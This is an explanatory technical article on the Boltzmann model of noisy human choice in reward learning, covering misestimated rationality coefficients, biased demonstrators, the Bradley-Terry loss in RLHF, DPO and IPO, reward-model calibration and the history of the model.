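The remaining proposition is that a learner grows more confident as its assumed β rises. The proof compares only the two ends of the range, and confidence doesn't always rise in between. With the two rewards just mentioned and equal priors, one motorway drive makes the learner 54% sure of the second reward at β = 1. Its confidence is back to 50% when β is very large, because a driver with either reward would then be certain to take the motorway. Confidence does usually rise with β when the candidate rewards have different best options.

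Underestimating β can also mislead a learner permanently. Suppose the commuter has β = 1 and rewards of 2 for the motorway, 1 for the high street and 0 for the riverside road, but the learner assumes β = 0.1. Under that assumption her choices should be almost random, so her clear preference for the motorway looks like evidence of extreme rewards. After a thousand evenings, the learner will typically favour rewards of 2, 0 and 0 over the true ones by about 2,100 to 1. This does no harm while the motorway is open, because it is the best road under both sets of rewards. If the motorway closes, the inferred rewards for the other two roads are equal, although she prefers the high street.

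### Simulations of both errors

Ghosal and colleagues tested both errors on a 10 by 10 grid of squares in four colours. Each candidate reward function assigned a value to each colour, scaled so that the squares of the four values added up to one. The learner therefore couldn't rescale the reward to make up for a wrong β. It received five pieces of feedback, then planned a route using its average estimate of the reward. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than moving at random.

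When the simulated person was noisier than the assumed β of 1 implied, regret was much higher than for a learner that knew the true β. Calibrating β first removed nearly all of the difference. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and presses of a stop button. When the person was less noisy than assumed, regret hardly changed, but the inferred colour values were further from the truth. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is that adding a constant to every value can leave behaviour unchanged. The exaggerated motorway reward above is another wrong reward that can still lead to good behaviour.

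Bajgar and colleagues ran a more recent experiment with QVIRL, their variational method. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and tested every combination of true and assumed value with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They ran each setting 30 times and compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

With little data, QVIRL did best when the assumed β was lower than the demonstrator's true β. A low β keeps a learner closer to its prior, as in the first table, which helps when it has seen only one demonstration. With more demonstrations, the assumed β explained more of the variation in the results, perhaps because they depended less on which demonstrations the learner happened to see. Slightly underestimating β was again safer than overestimating it.

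This supports the earlier advice, but the best amount of underestimation depends on how much data there is. It doesn't show how much reward a policy loses when β is wrong, because predicting the best action less confidently doesn't necessarily lead to a worse policy.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner that picks its own questions uses β twice, first to decide what to ask and then to interpret the answer. Asking for a demonstration lets the person select from everything she could have done, but if she chooses very noisily, she will often demonstrate something that reveals little about what she wants.

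For example, suppose a person cares about one of ten features and wants either more or less of it. She has 40 options. For each feature, one option raises it and another lowers it, and the remaining 20 change nothing. An option is worth 1 to her if it moves her feature the right way, −1 if it moves it the wrong way, and 0 otherwise. The learner can ask for a demonstration, in which she picks from all 40 options, or a comparison, in which she picks between the two options for one feature. At β = 0.5, the comparison gives 1.7 times as much information on average, because it excludes the 20 options that change nothing and reveal nothing about her preference. At β = 3, the demonstration gives nine times as much information as the comparison. She picks her best option about 35% of the time and each of the others less than 2% of the time, so her choice often points to the feature she cares about,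 while a comparison has only a one in ten chance of being about that feature.

A common rule of thumb is to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues consider it unreliable because the same reversal appeared in their grid even when β was equal for all types of feedback.

They also separated the two uses of β, interpreting answers and choosing questions, by giving the learner the correct value for one, both or neither. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for the stop button and 10 for comparisons, and correct values mattered most for choosing questions. The default underestimated the reliability of comparisons, which does little harm when interpreting an answer but leads the learner to request the wrong type of feedback.

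In another test the learner used β = 10 for every feedback type, when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for the stop button. Demonstrations were now the most reliable type, and the learner mostly selected them even with the wrong values. But it gave them too much weight, so the right values mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing which type to request. An engineer who doesn't know the coefficients can't tell in advance which of these situations applies.

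### When the person isn't Boltzmann-rational

So far we have assumed that the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula for some value of β. But people also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes exactly.

Suppose the commuter is so short-sighted that at the slip road she considers only the toll of 1 and ignores the time she will save, which is worth 3 to her. Driving on has no toll and saves no time. At β = 1 she refuses the slip road 73% of the time. A learner that assumes she plans ahead compares two hypotheses, that the time saved is worth 3 to her or that it is worth nothing. If it starts with even odds and she refuses on seven evenings out of ten, its odds will be about 9,300 to 1 that she places no value on her time, which is less accurate than the even odds it started with.

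Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that treating biased people as merely noisy could give worse results than keeping the prior. They represented biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which computes an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of what follows. For instance, short-sighted people discount later rewards too heavily, and optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes. A learner that identified the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

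They also found that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. A driver who plans well may do the same thing whether she likes high or low speeds, because only one manoeuvre makes sense in the traffic ahead. A short-sighted driver who likes high speeds may start to overtake, while one who likes low speeds stays in her lane, so her preference shows. In 20 small random environments, every bias they tried except a distorted view of gains and losses made the person easier to learn from than a perfect planner, at some strength of the bias and given enough data. Boltzmann noise also helped, because how often the person makes a mistake reveals how much reward it loses.

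Ghosal and colleagues later asked how much of the damage a learner could avoid by keeping the Boltzmann model and fitting β. Their simulated people chose with β = 1 according to distorted values, so a learner that assumed β = 1 assumed the right amount of noise but the wrong values. A learner that fits β treats the distortion as extra noise. For the short-sighted commuter, the fitted β would be zero because she usually picks the worse option. The learner would then ignore her choices and keep its prior.

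Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who judge an experience by its most intense moment. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly, with standard errors of about 0.1. As expected, for demonstrations from short-sighted people, assuming β = 0.5 reduced the disadvantage of not fitting β, and assuming β = 5 increased it.

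Fitting didn't help with optimists and pessimists. When these biases were very strong, the person's behaviour was about equally far from what the Boltzmann model predicts under every candidate reward, so the learner couldn't tell the rewards apart. Extreme short-sightedness caused the same problem because the Boltzmann model could match the behaviour closely with almost any reward. A good fit to behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner has found what the person wants.

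### Evidence from seven people

Ghosal and colleagues' study of real people used the same kind of grid. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second and kept moving in the same direction if they pressed nothing. When comparing routes, they had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. The learner used either β = 1 or the β fitted to each participant.

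| Feedback | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between them | Much lower regret | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so assuming β = 1 underestimated their rationality, but this did little harm. The largest benefit came when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request, because it could then avoid asking for clumsy demonstrations.

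These results agree with the simulations, but they come from only seven people, who each completed five of the 35 trials. The error bars treat the trials as separate observations. If the significance tests did too, the p-values are too small. The researchers also made one type of feedback hard and the other easy, the situation where a single default β should do worst. The study shows that the problem can occur with real people, but it provides little evidence of how often it does.

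### How much harm a small error can do

No model of human choice is perfect, and even a nearly correct one can lead to badly wrong inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts, with the observed actions as her most likely ones, while the inferred reward has more than half the largest possible squared error.

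The construction alters the person's behaviour only at the actions the learner observed. In the paper's example, actions range from 0 to 1, and a number θ determines whether the person prefers low or high ones. She follows the Boltzmann formula, except that if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely to choose an action in one tiny interval. The interval can be narrow enough that her overall behaviour hardly changes. But if the learner's only observation falls inside it, the learner should conclude that θ is almost zero, and one using the plain formula misses this completely. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice.

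They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence compares the person's choice probabilities with the model's, averaged over the states she visits. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change. The result requires c to be positive, which rules out an action whose probability falls as a parameter rises and later recovers. Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the reward error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, so an engineer can't assume it holds.

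The guarantee can also be too loose to use. For short-sighted people, the limit on the divergence depends on the true and assumed discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true factor of 0.9 and an assumed factor of 0.99, the limit is 900, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem also measures error as the distance between reward parameters, so a harmless rescaling counts as an error.

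Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, misjudged how the environment worked, or were still learning the task. Errors in the inferred reward stayed small when the model of the demonstrator was nearly right. For a test based on human data, they trained a program to imitate ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. They then mixed this program with a near-optimal player in different proportions to get models of varying accuracy. More accurate models gave smaller errors in the inferred position of the landing pad.

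This test is fairly easy, because the learner had to infer only one number and mixing in more of the right answer corrects every bias at once. A better psychological theory, by contrast, might correct only one of two biases that had been cancelling each other out.

Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward itself because a small error can cause a large loss in a new environment, and they saw no way to limit that loss without knowing the environment. Villin and colleagues now provide such a limit for a known set of environments. Apart from the error due to limited data, the learner's loss is at most a constant multiple of the expert's own. They assume that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. A wrong temperature satisfies this assumption if it is close enough to the right one, but the short-sighted commuter does not. She usually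 avoids the motorway when she has to pay at the slip road, but would choose at random there if she paid the same toll at the end of the trip. Someone who plans ahead would treat the two tolls alike.

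## The model inside reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model to train the reward model, and its assumptions carry through to the finished chatbot.

### One comparison

A labeller reads a question and two answers, A and B, and prefers A. The *reward model* is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces one number for each answer. Suppose it currently gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.3 − 0.8) = 0.38, where σ is the logistic function. Training reduces the negative logarithm of this probability:

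loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss here is 0.97. Its slope with respect to the gap in scores is −(1 − σ(gap)), so the push towards a larger gap equals the probability the reward model gave to the response the labeller rejected, which is 0.62 here. If the reward model had already scored A higher by 2, the push would have been only 0.12. Labels that the model predicted badly therefore change it most.

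If 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 prefer A, the upward and downward training effects on the reward gap cancel when the predicted probability of choosing A is also 73%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. If 60 prefer A, the gap settles at about 0.41.

The loss omits the rationality coefficient β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. If the labellers choose with some other β, the fitted scores are β times their rewards, plus a constant.

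#### When all the labels agree

If everybody prefers A, no finite reward gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes the labels more probable. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If each update increased the gap by the gradient, the gap would be about 4.6 after 100 updates and 9.2 after 10,000.

This happens easily in real data, because a pair with one label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a few labels can all favor A even if only 80% of people would prefer it. With three labels, that happens 51% of the time.

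Conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the gap finite, since one network has to score them all. Engineers also stop training early. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a different work from the statistical review of the same name, says the most common practice is to go through the data only once. Engineers can also penalise large gaps. With a penalty of 0.1 times half the square of the gap, a single label produces a gap of 1.6. Lowering the multiplier to 0.01 raises the gap to 3.4. The size of a fitted gap therefore depends on the training settings as well as on how strongly people preferred one answer.

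### The random-answer term

The deep-learning version of this method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari games, with people comparing video clips one to two seconds long. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. A neural network controlled the agent and learned to earn more predicted reward.
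2. People compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and could also mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A second network learned to predict reward from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss with each clip's total reward as its score.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. It did less well on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons, and never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, a task with no ready-made reward function. These results show that the learned rewards were useful for training, but rewards can be useful even if people's choices don't follow the formula closely.

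Christiano and colleagues changed the formula in one respect. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. The probability of preferring the first clip becomes

0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap)

This is the lapse term that psychologists add to softmax, with the lapse rate fixed by hand. The table shows how often a person would pick the worse clip under each model.

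| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 29% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 18% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 5.0% |

Lowering β can account for more mistakes on easy pairs, but only by predicting many more on hard ones. The predicted error rate still falls towards zero as the reward gap grows, whereas the random-answer term keeps it from falling below 5%.

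The random-answer term also limits the effect of a careless click. Suppose the reward model puts one clip ahead by 6 and a person picks the other. Under the plain loss, the gradient that shrinks the gap has magnitude 0.998, almost the largest possible. With the random-answer term it is 0.04, because a careless click is now a much likelier explanation than a wrong reward estimate. The disadvantage is that a correct label also has little effect when the current estimate is badly wrong.

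The random-answer term doesn't stop gaps from growing without limit, and can make the problem worse. If 90% of people prefer a clip, the fitted gap is 2.8 with the term and 2.2 without it, because the term accounts for some of the dissent as random answers. With the term, the gap becomes infinite at 95% agreement, while under the plain formula it does so only when everyone agrees. Christiano and colleagues therefore still needed a penalty on large network weights, which they adjusted by testing predictions on comparisons kept out of training.

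"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that its changes to the basic method helped in early experiments. Later experiments removed components one at a time, including the weight penalty but not the assumption that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, so we don't know how much that assumption contributed. Many of the experiments also used a simulated labeller that always picked the clip with more reward. The assumption was false for that labeller, and the method still worked.

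The standard loss in the textbook leaves out the chance that a choice is made uniformly at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) brings it back as a parameter in a model of how language models, rather than people, choose.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Engineers next tune the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model. This is Ortega and Braun's problem again, with the reference model as the default and λ in place of 1/β, so it has the same solution. For one question, the best model gives answer y the probability

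π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all possible answers.

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/λ). The table uses λ = 0.5 and a reference model that gives the two answers equal probability.

| Labellers who prefer A | Fitted gap | Odds multiplied by | Tuned model chooses A over B |
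|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 73% | 1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 81 | 98.8% |

Suppose labellers value A over B equally strongly in the first two rows, but those in the first row were tired. Their noisier choices produce the same reward model as a weaker preference would, so the chatbot gives the worse answer 31% of the time instead of 12%. In general, if r is the labellers' true reward, the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to π_ref × exp(βr/λ), so the labellers' noise and the engineer's penalty affect it only through the ratio β/λ.

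If λ were 1, the tuned model would choose A as often as the labellers did, including by mistake. A smaller λ makes the model more consistent than they were. An engineer can therefore lower λ to compensate for noise that affects all the labels equally. This doesn't work if labellers are careful about cooking questions and careless about tax questions, because the same λ applies to both.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the agent, which removes the effect of the labellers' overall noise level. If every labeller became half as consistent, the fitted rewards would halve, and the rescaling would restore their original size. In the language-model work that Rafailov and colleagues describe, researchers shifted the average reward to zero. This leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so their size still depends on the noise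 level.

### Direct preference optimisation

Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and rearranging it gives

r(y) = λ ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ ln Z

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this equation makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Any tuned model π is the best model for *some* reward, and the equation gives that reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The awkward part is Z, a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other:

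r(A) − r(B) = λ [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

Putting this gap into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(λ [ln(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

Engineers can train the language model on this loss directly. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As with a reward model, the update is larger when the implied rewards predict the label badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's answers were as good as or better than RLHF's in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

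#### Two meanings of β

The coefficient that Rafailov and colleagues call β is λ, not a measure of how noisy the labellers are. If 73% of labellers prefer A, DPO multiplies the odds of A by 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, even though the labellers and their labels are the same.

The rationality coefficient β and the penalty weight λ are still connected. If we put β back into the derivation, the number in front of the bracket becomes β × λ. An engineer who sets that number to 0.1 is training with λ = 0.1 if the labellers' β is 1, but with λ = 0.2 if their β is 0.5. Noisier labels make the preferences look weaker, so in the second case the tuned model stays closer to the reference model, as if the engineer had doubled the penalty.

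*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a third convention. It multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, so its β is 1/λ, and a larger β lets the model move further from the reference model.

#### Unanimous labels again

The KL penalty cannot offset an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if A always beats B, the best model never gives answer B, whatever the value of λ. They argue that ordinary RLHF avoids this in practice because engineers keep the reward model from fitting the labels perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection, although engineers can still stop training early.

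"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to the log odds, which the Bradley-Terry model uses as the reward gap between two answers. Going from 50% to 73% agreement adds 1 to the gap, and so does going from 99% to 99.6%. The gap grows without limit as agreement nears 100%, and it can overwhelm the penalty for moving away from the original model. The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards an answer for the probability that people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. That probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. If A and B are the only answers and equally common as rivals, IPO with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 multiplies the odds of A by 1.6 when 73% of people prefer A and by 2.7 when everybody does.

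IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to be true, but its result depends on which answers each one is compared with. An answer can get a higher reward because people compared it with worse ones.

### How well the model fits

Minimizing the loss produces scores even when no scores could explain the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities in KL divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often people compared them. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the scores therefore depend on which comparisons the engineers collected.

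For example, suppose three quarters of labellers rank A above B above C, the rest rank them in the opposite order, and nobody makes mistakes. Then 75% of labellers prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer A to C. Under the Boltzmann model, no set of scores can produce all three percentages, because scores that give 75% for the first two comparisons give 90% for the third.

| How often people compare A with C | Fitted gap between A and C | Predicted preference for A over C |
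|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.20 | 90% |
| As often as the other pairs | 1.51 | 82% |
| Ten times as often | 1.16 | 76% |

With λ = 0.5, tuning would multiply the odds of A over C by 81 in the top row and by 10 in the bottom row, although the labellers want the same things in both.

#### Predicting the winner

The simplest test is how often a reward model picks the answer that people preferred. *DualEval* (2026) checked two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on 891 comparisons in which people clearly preferred one answer. The proprietary model was right in 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the subject, and did best on mathematics. The public model was right in 57% to 71%. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to give the probability that people would prefer one answer to another. Its judgments agreed with human annotations 73% of the time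 on the PandaLM data set, more often than GPT-4's did.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. The labellers in the earlier example agree 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of their labels. Accuracy also depends only on which score is higher, so it can't distinguish the logistic curve from any other rising curve.

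#### Testing the curve

Comparisons of just two options don't force the logistic form, so its fit has to be tested on data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns the curve by alternating between estimating each competitor's strength and fitting the non-decreasing curve that best turns differences in strength into winning probabilities. On football, baseball and tennis results, learning the curve could improve both predictions and rankings. This is evidence against always assuming a logistic curve, but sports results may behave differently from people's judgements of text.

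Comparisons between language models often cover too narrow a range of scores to test the logistic curve. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), people compared marketing ideas from different language models, and the fitted scores imply that the top model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time. The logistic curve is almost straight over that range, so a cumulative normal curve or a straight line would fit about as well. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing very few votes can change which language models rank highest under Bradley-Terry, another sign of how close the scores can be.

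#### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time. Calibration matters more than accuracy for tuning, which depends on the size of the gaps between reward scores. *WildReward* (2026) tested calibration by predicting the winner with σ(a × gap + b), fitting a and b on half of a benchmark and checking the predictions on the other half. On average, predicted and actual accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points. The slope a acts as a rationality coefficient, here fitted after training instead of fixed at 1. The result supports the logistic shape, although this reward model was trained on ratings on an ordered scale, not with the Bradley-Terry loss.

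Li and colleagues also found that fitting a single number can achieve much of the improvement from full retraining. They compared the probabilities that two untuned language models gave when judging pairs of answers with the share of ten votes each answer received. Dividing the models' log odds by a single fitted temperature reduced the mean squared error from 0.116 to 0.084 for one model and from 0.178 to 0.117 for the other. Their best full retraining reached 0.076 and 0.089, so the temperature alone achieved 81% and 68% of the improvement. The votes came from Gemini playing different personas, so this is evidence only about matching simulated voters.

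A single slope can't correct errors that vary from question to question or favour answers from particular language models. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten questions with a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. The relation between an answer's score and its rank differed between questions, so the same score could mean an excellent answer to one question and an ordinary answer to another. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models overvalued answers from certain language models, compared with how often people preferred those models on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena. Its correction reduced this bias, including for language models that weren't used to develop it.

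I think these results support the logistic curve more than β = 1. The curve can give accurate probabilities with a fitted slope, but the training loss doesn't ensure that the slope is right or the same for every question.

### What developers use now

The textbook reports that most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models, which it calls a useful approximation that often works well. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, which an ordinary classifier can also learn to do. Ranking is enough if a chatbot writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but tuning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a gap of 2 and a gap of 1 lead to different models.

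Human comparisons now make up a smaller share of training than they once did. In InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, the reward model supplied the target for the whole final stage. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and the reward for these needs no model of human choice. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on such problems and added preference reward models in a last stage that mixed reasoning with general tasks. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them all. Kimi K3, for example, combines nine.

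Some labels come from language models instead of people, and language models' choices may also violate the Boltzmann model's assumptions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models' choices satisfy six conditions from economic theory. Their preferences were almost always transitive, with scores between 0.957 and 1, so they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which most derivations of the Boltzmann formula assume.

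## How the model spread and why it became the default

By 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained robots on human comparisons, researchers had spent about ten years using the Boltzmann formula to infer what people want. Ghosal and colleagues describe several groups that converged on it at about the same time for different reasons. The earliest they list are a team of cognitive scientists and two teams working on inverse reinforcement learning, who all published in 2007 or 2008.

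### Guessing other people's goals

Cognitive scientists wanted to explain how an observer guesses someone's goal from their movements. Philosophers and psychologists had already proposed that observers expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, but this was too vague to predict anyone's judgements in detail. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) turned the idea into Bayesian inference, in which the observer reasons backwards from actions to goals. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) used the Boltzmann formula to model the actions and called it a "soft" principle of rationality. In this model, β controls how often the observer expects someone to leave the best path for no apparent reason.

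*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reported three experiments in which participants watched dots, described as intelligent aliens, move around simple mazes.

- In the first, 16 people saw 99 unfinished paths and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle and others had a wall with a gap.
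- In the second, 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.
- In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

The researchers compared four models of the observer. All four used the Boltzmann formula for the alien's movements but made different assumptions about its goals. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

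| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

β determines how much a detour tells the observer. Suppose going round the wall costs an alien two extra steps if it is heading for goal B but saves it two steps if it is heading for goal A. If the observer considers only this choice, seeing the alien go round favours A by 55 to 1 at β = 2, but by only 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.5.

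In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5, because it could explain detours only as noise. The best β rose to 2 when the model allowed the alien to change its goal. As with the drivers' unrecorded errands, a model that leaves out a reason for someone's behaviour makes them look less rational.

These correlations are good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way, at least in simple mazes. They are weak evidence for the exponential form, because no model used a different rule for noise. In a similar experiment in the 2007 paper, the fixed-goal model's correlation stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 as β rose from 0.25 to 4. Baker and colleagues also say that future research should test the assumption that agents choose probabilistically according to value.

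The experiments also measured what observers expect of someone moving through a maze, which may differ from how people really choose. The 2009 paper raises this possibility itself, comparing it to intuitive physics, where people's mental models can be simpler than the world. The difference would matter for preference learning, which needs an accurate model of the person making the choices.

Cognitive scientists have since extended the approach. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another, and *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* adapts the approach to social emotions.

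### Two routes into inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir wanted to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. They meant to use it to find out what someone prefers and to learn to act from demonstrations. Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood, and the Boltzmann formula provided one.

Ziebart and colleagues modelled drivers using data they describe as "inherently noisy and imperfect". They wanted a single well-defined distribution over a driver's decisions that kept the performance guarantees of earlier methods. In an extended abstract, Ziebart and colleagues give a more practical motive: demonstrating good behaviour is often easier than tuning an agent's parameters by hand.

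The three groups all used an exponential to turn values into probabilities, but they put different quantities in it and so didn't share a theory of how people plan. Ramachandran and Amir used Q-values, which assume no later mistakes, and Ziebart and colleagues used the total reward of a whole route. In the 2007 paper by Baker and colleagues, an action's value is lowered by the mistakes the agent is expected to make later, with no bonus for randomness. Such an agent would avoid a junction where it often goes wrong, which the soft Q-value model described earlier can't predict.

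Maximum entropy began as a rule that modellers should assume nothing beyond the data. In 2009, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, presented the same principle as a way to model and predict human decisions. This is a stronger claim, which needs evidence about how people make decisions.

Citations are an unreliable guide to this history. The 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues cites early work on inverse reinforcement learning by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, but not Luce, Ziebart, or Ramachandran and Amir. Later authors often credit Luce. Ghosal and colleagues cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for the noisy-rational model, although their theory of expected utility contains no noise.

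### From driving to chatbots

Roboticists used the model to predict what people would do next. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) cites systems in which a robot helped a person reach a goal it didn't know, using only what it observed during that task. Early work in inverse reinforcement learning usually expressed the reward as a weighted sum of designer-chosen features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) argues that many realistic problems need a more flexible reward function, and represents the reward with a neural network.

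Ghosal and colleagues say that economists' approach to preferences inspired the move from demonstrations to comparisons. The formula stayed the same, but the choice set shrank from every possible trajectory to two. Meanwhile, other researchers were learning people's preferences from corrections, off switches, spoken instructions and hand-written rewards. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula could cover all of these. Christiano and colleagues' work on comparisons led to the reward models that engineers now use for chatbots.

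### Economists had the equations first

In 1987, two decades before the work on inverse reinforcement learning, the economist John Rust published a model with the same choice probabilities. It is one of the dynamic discrete choice models described earlier. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that its Gumbel noise represents whatever the person cares about but the analyst can't see.

In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that choice probabilities determine the differences between the values of actions. An analyst can therefore estimate a person's preferences without solving her whole planning problem again for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, published in 2007, still had to check and update its plan at every step.

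Pitis writes that reinforcement learning developed largely separately from these foundations. The two lines of work have since converged. In November 2026, van der Laan and colleagues published a version of a method that applies equally to Rust's model and to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method puts confidence intervals on quantities such as how well a new policy would serve the person.

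### Why it caught on

The Boltzmann model gives every option a nonzero probability, so it can fit noisy data. This is the best-documented reason for adopting the model, since Ziebart and colleagues cite noisy data in their abstract. It explains why researchers stopped assuming perfect choice, but not why they picked this formula, because a constant error rate would also have given every option a nonzero probability. A slot machine experiment by Daw and colleagues supports the choice of formula, since softmax (the Boltzmann formula) predicted people's choices better than a constant error rate did.

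**The likelihood is easy to optimise.** Suppose each option c has a list of features f(c), and its reward is a weighted sum of them with weights θ. With β absorbed into the weights, the logarithm of the probability of choosing c is

θ · f(c) − ln Σ exp(θ · f(c′))

The first term is linear in θ and the second is the negative of a convex function, so the whole expression is concave. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. The gradient is also simple. It equals the features of the chosen option minus the average features the model predicts.

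The guarantee fails when the learner scores actions by ordinary Q-values, because each Q-value depends on the best later plan, which can change with the weights. It also fails when a neural network computes the reward. So concavity can't explain why the model is popular for training chatbots. The likelihood does remain smooth, however, which training a neural network requires.

For comparisons of two options, Thurstone's normal curve and the Boltzmann formula both give a concave likelihood. The Boltzmann formula has a clearer advantage with longer lists, where it requires only a sum, while Thurstone's model generally requires a difficult integral.

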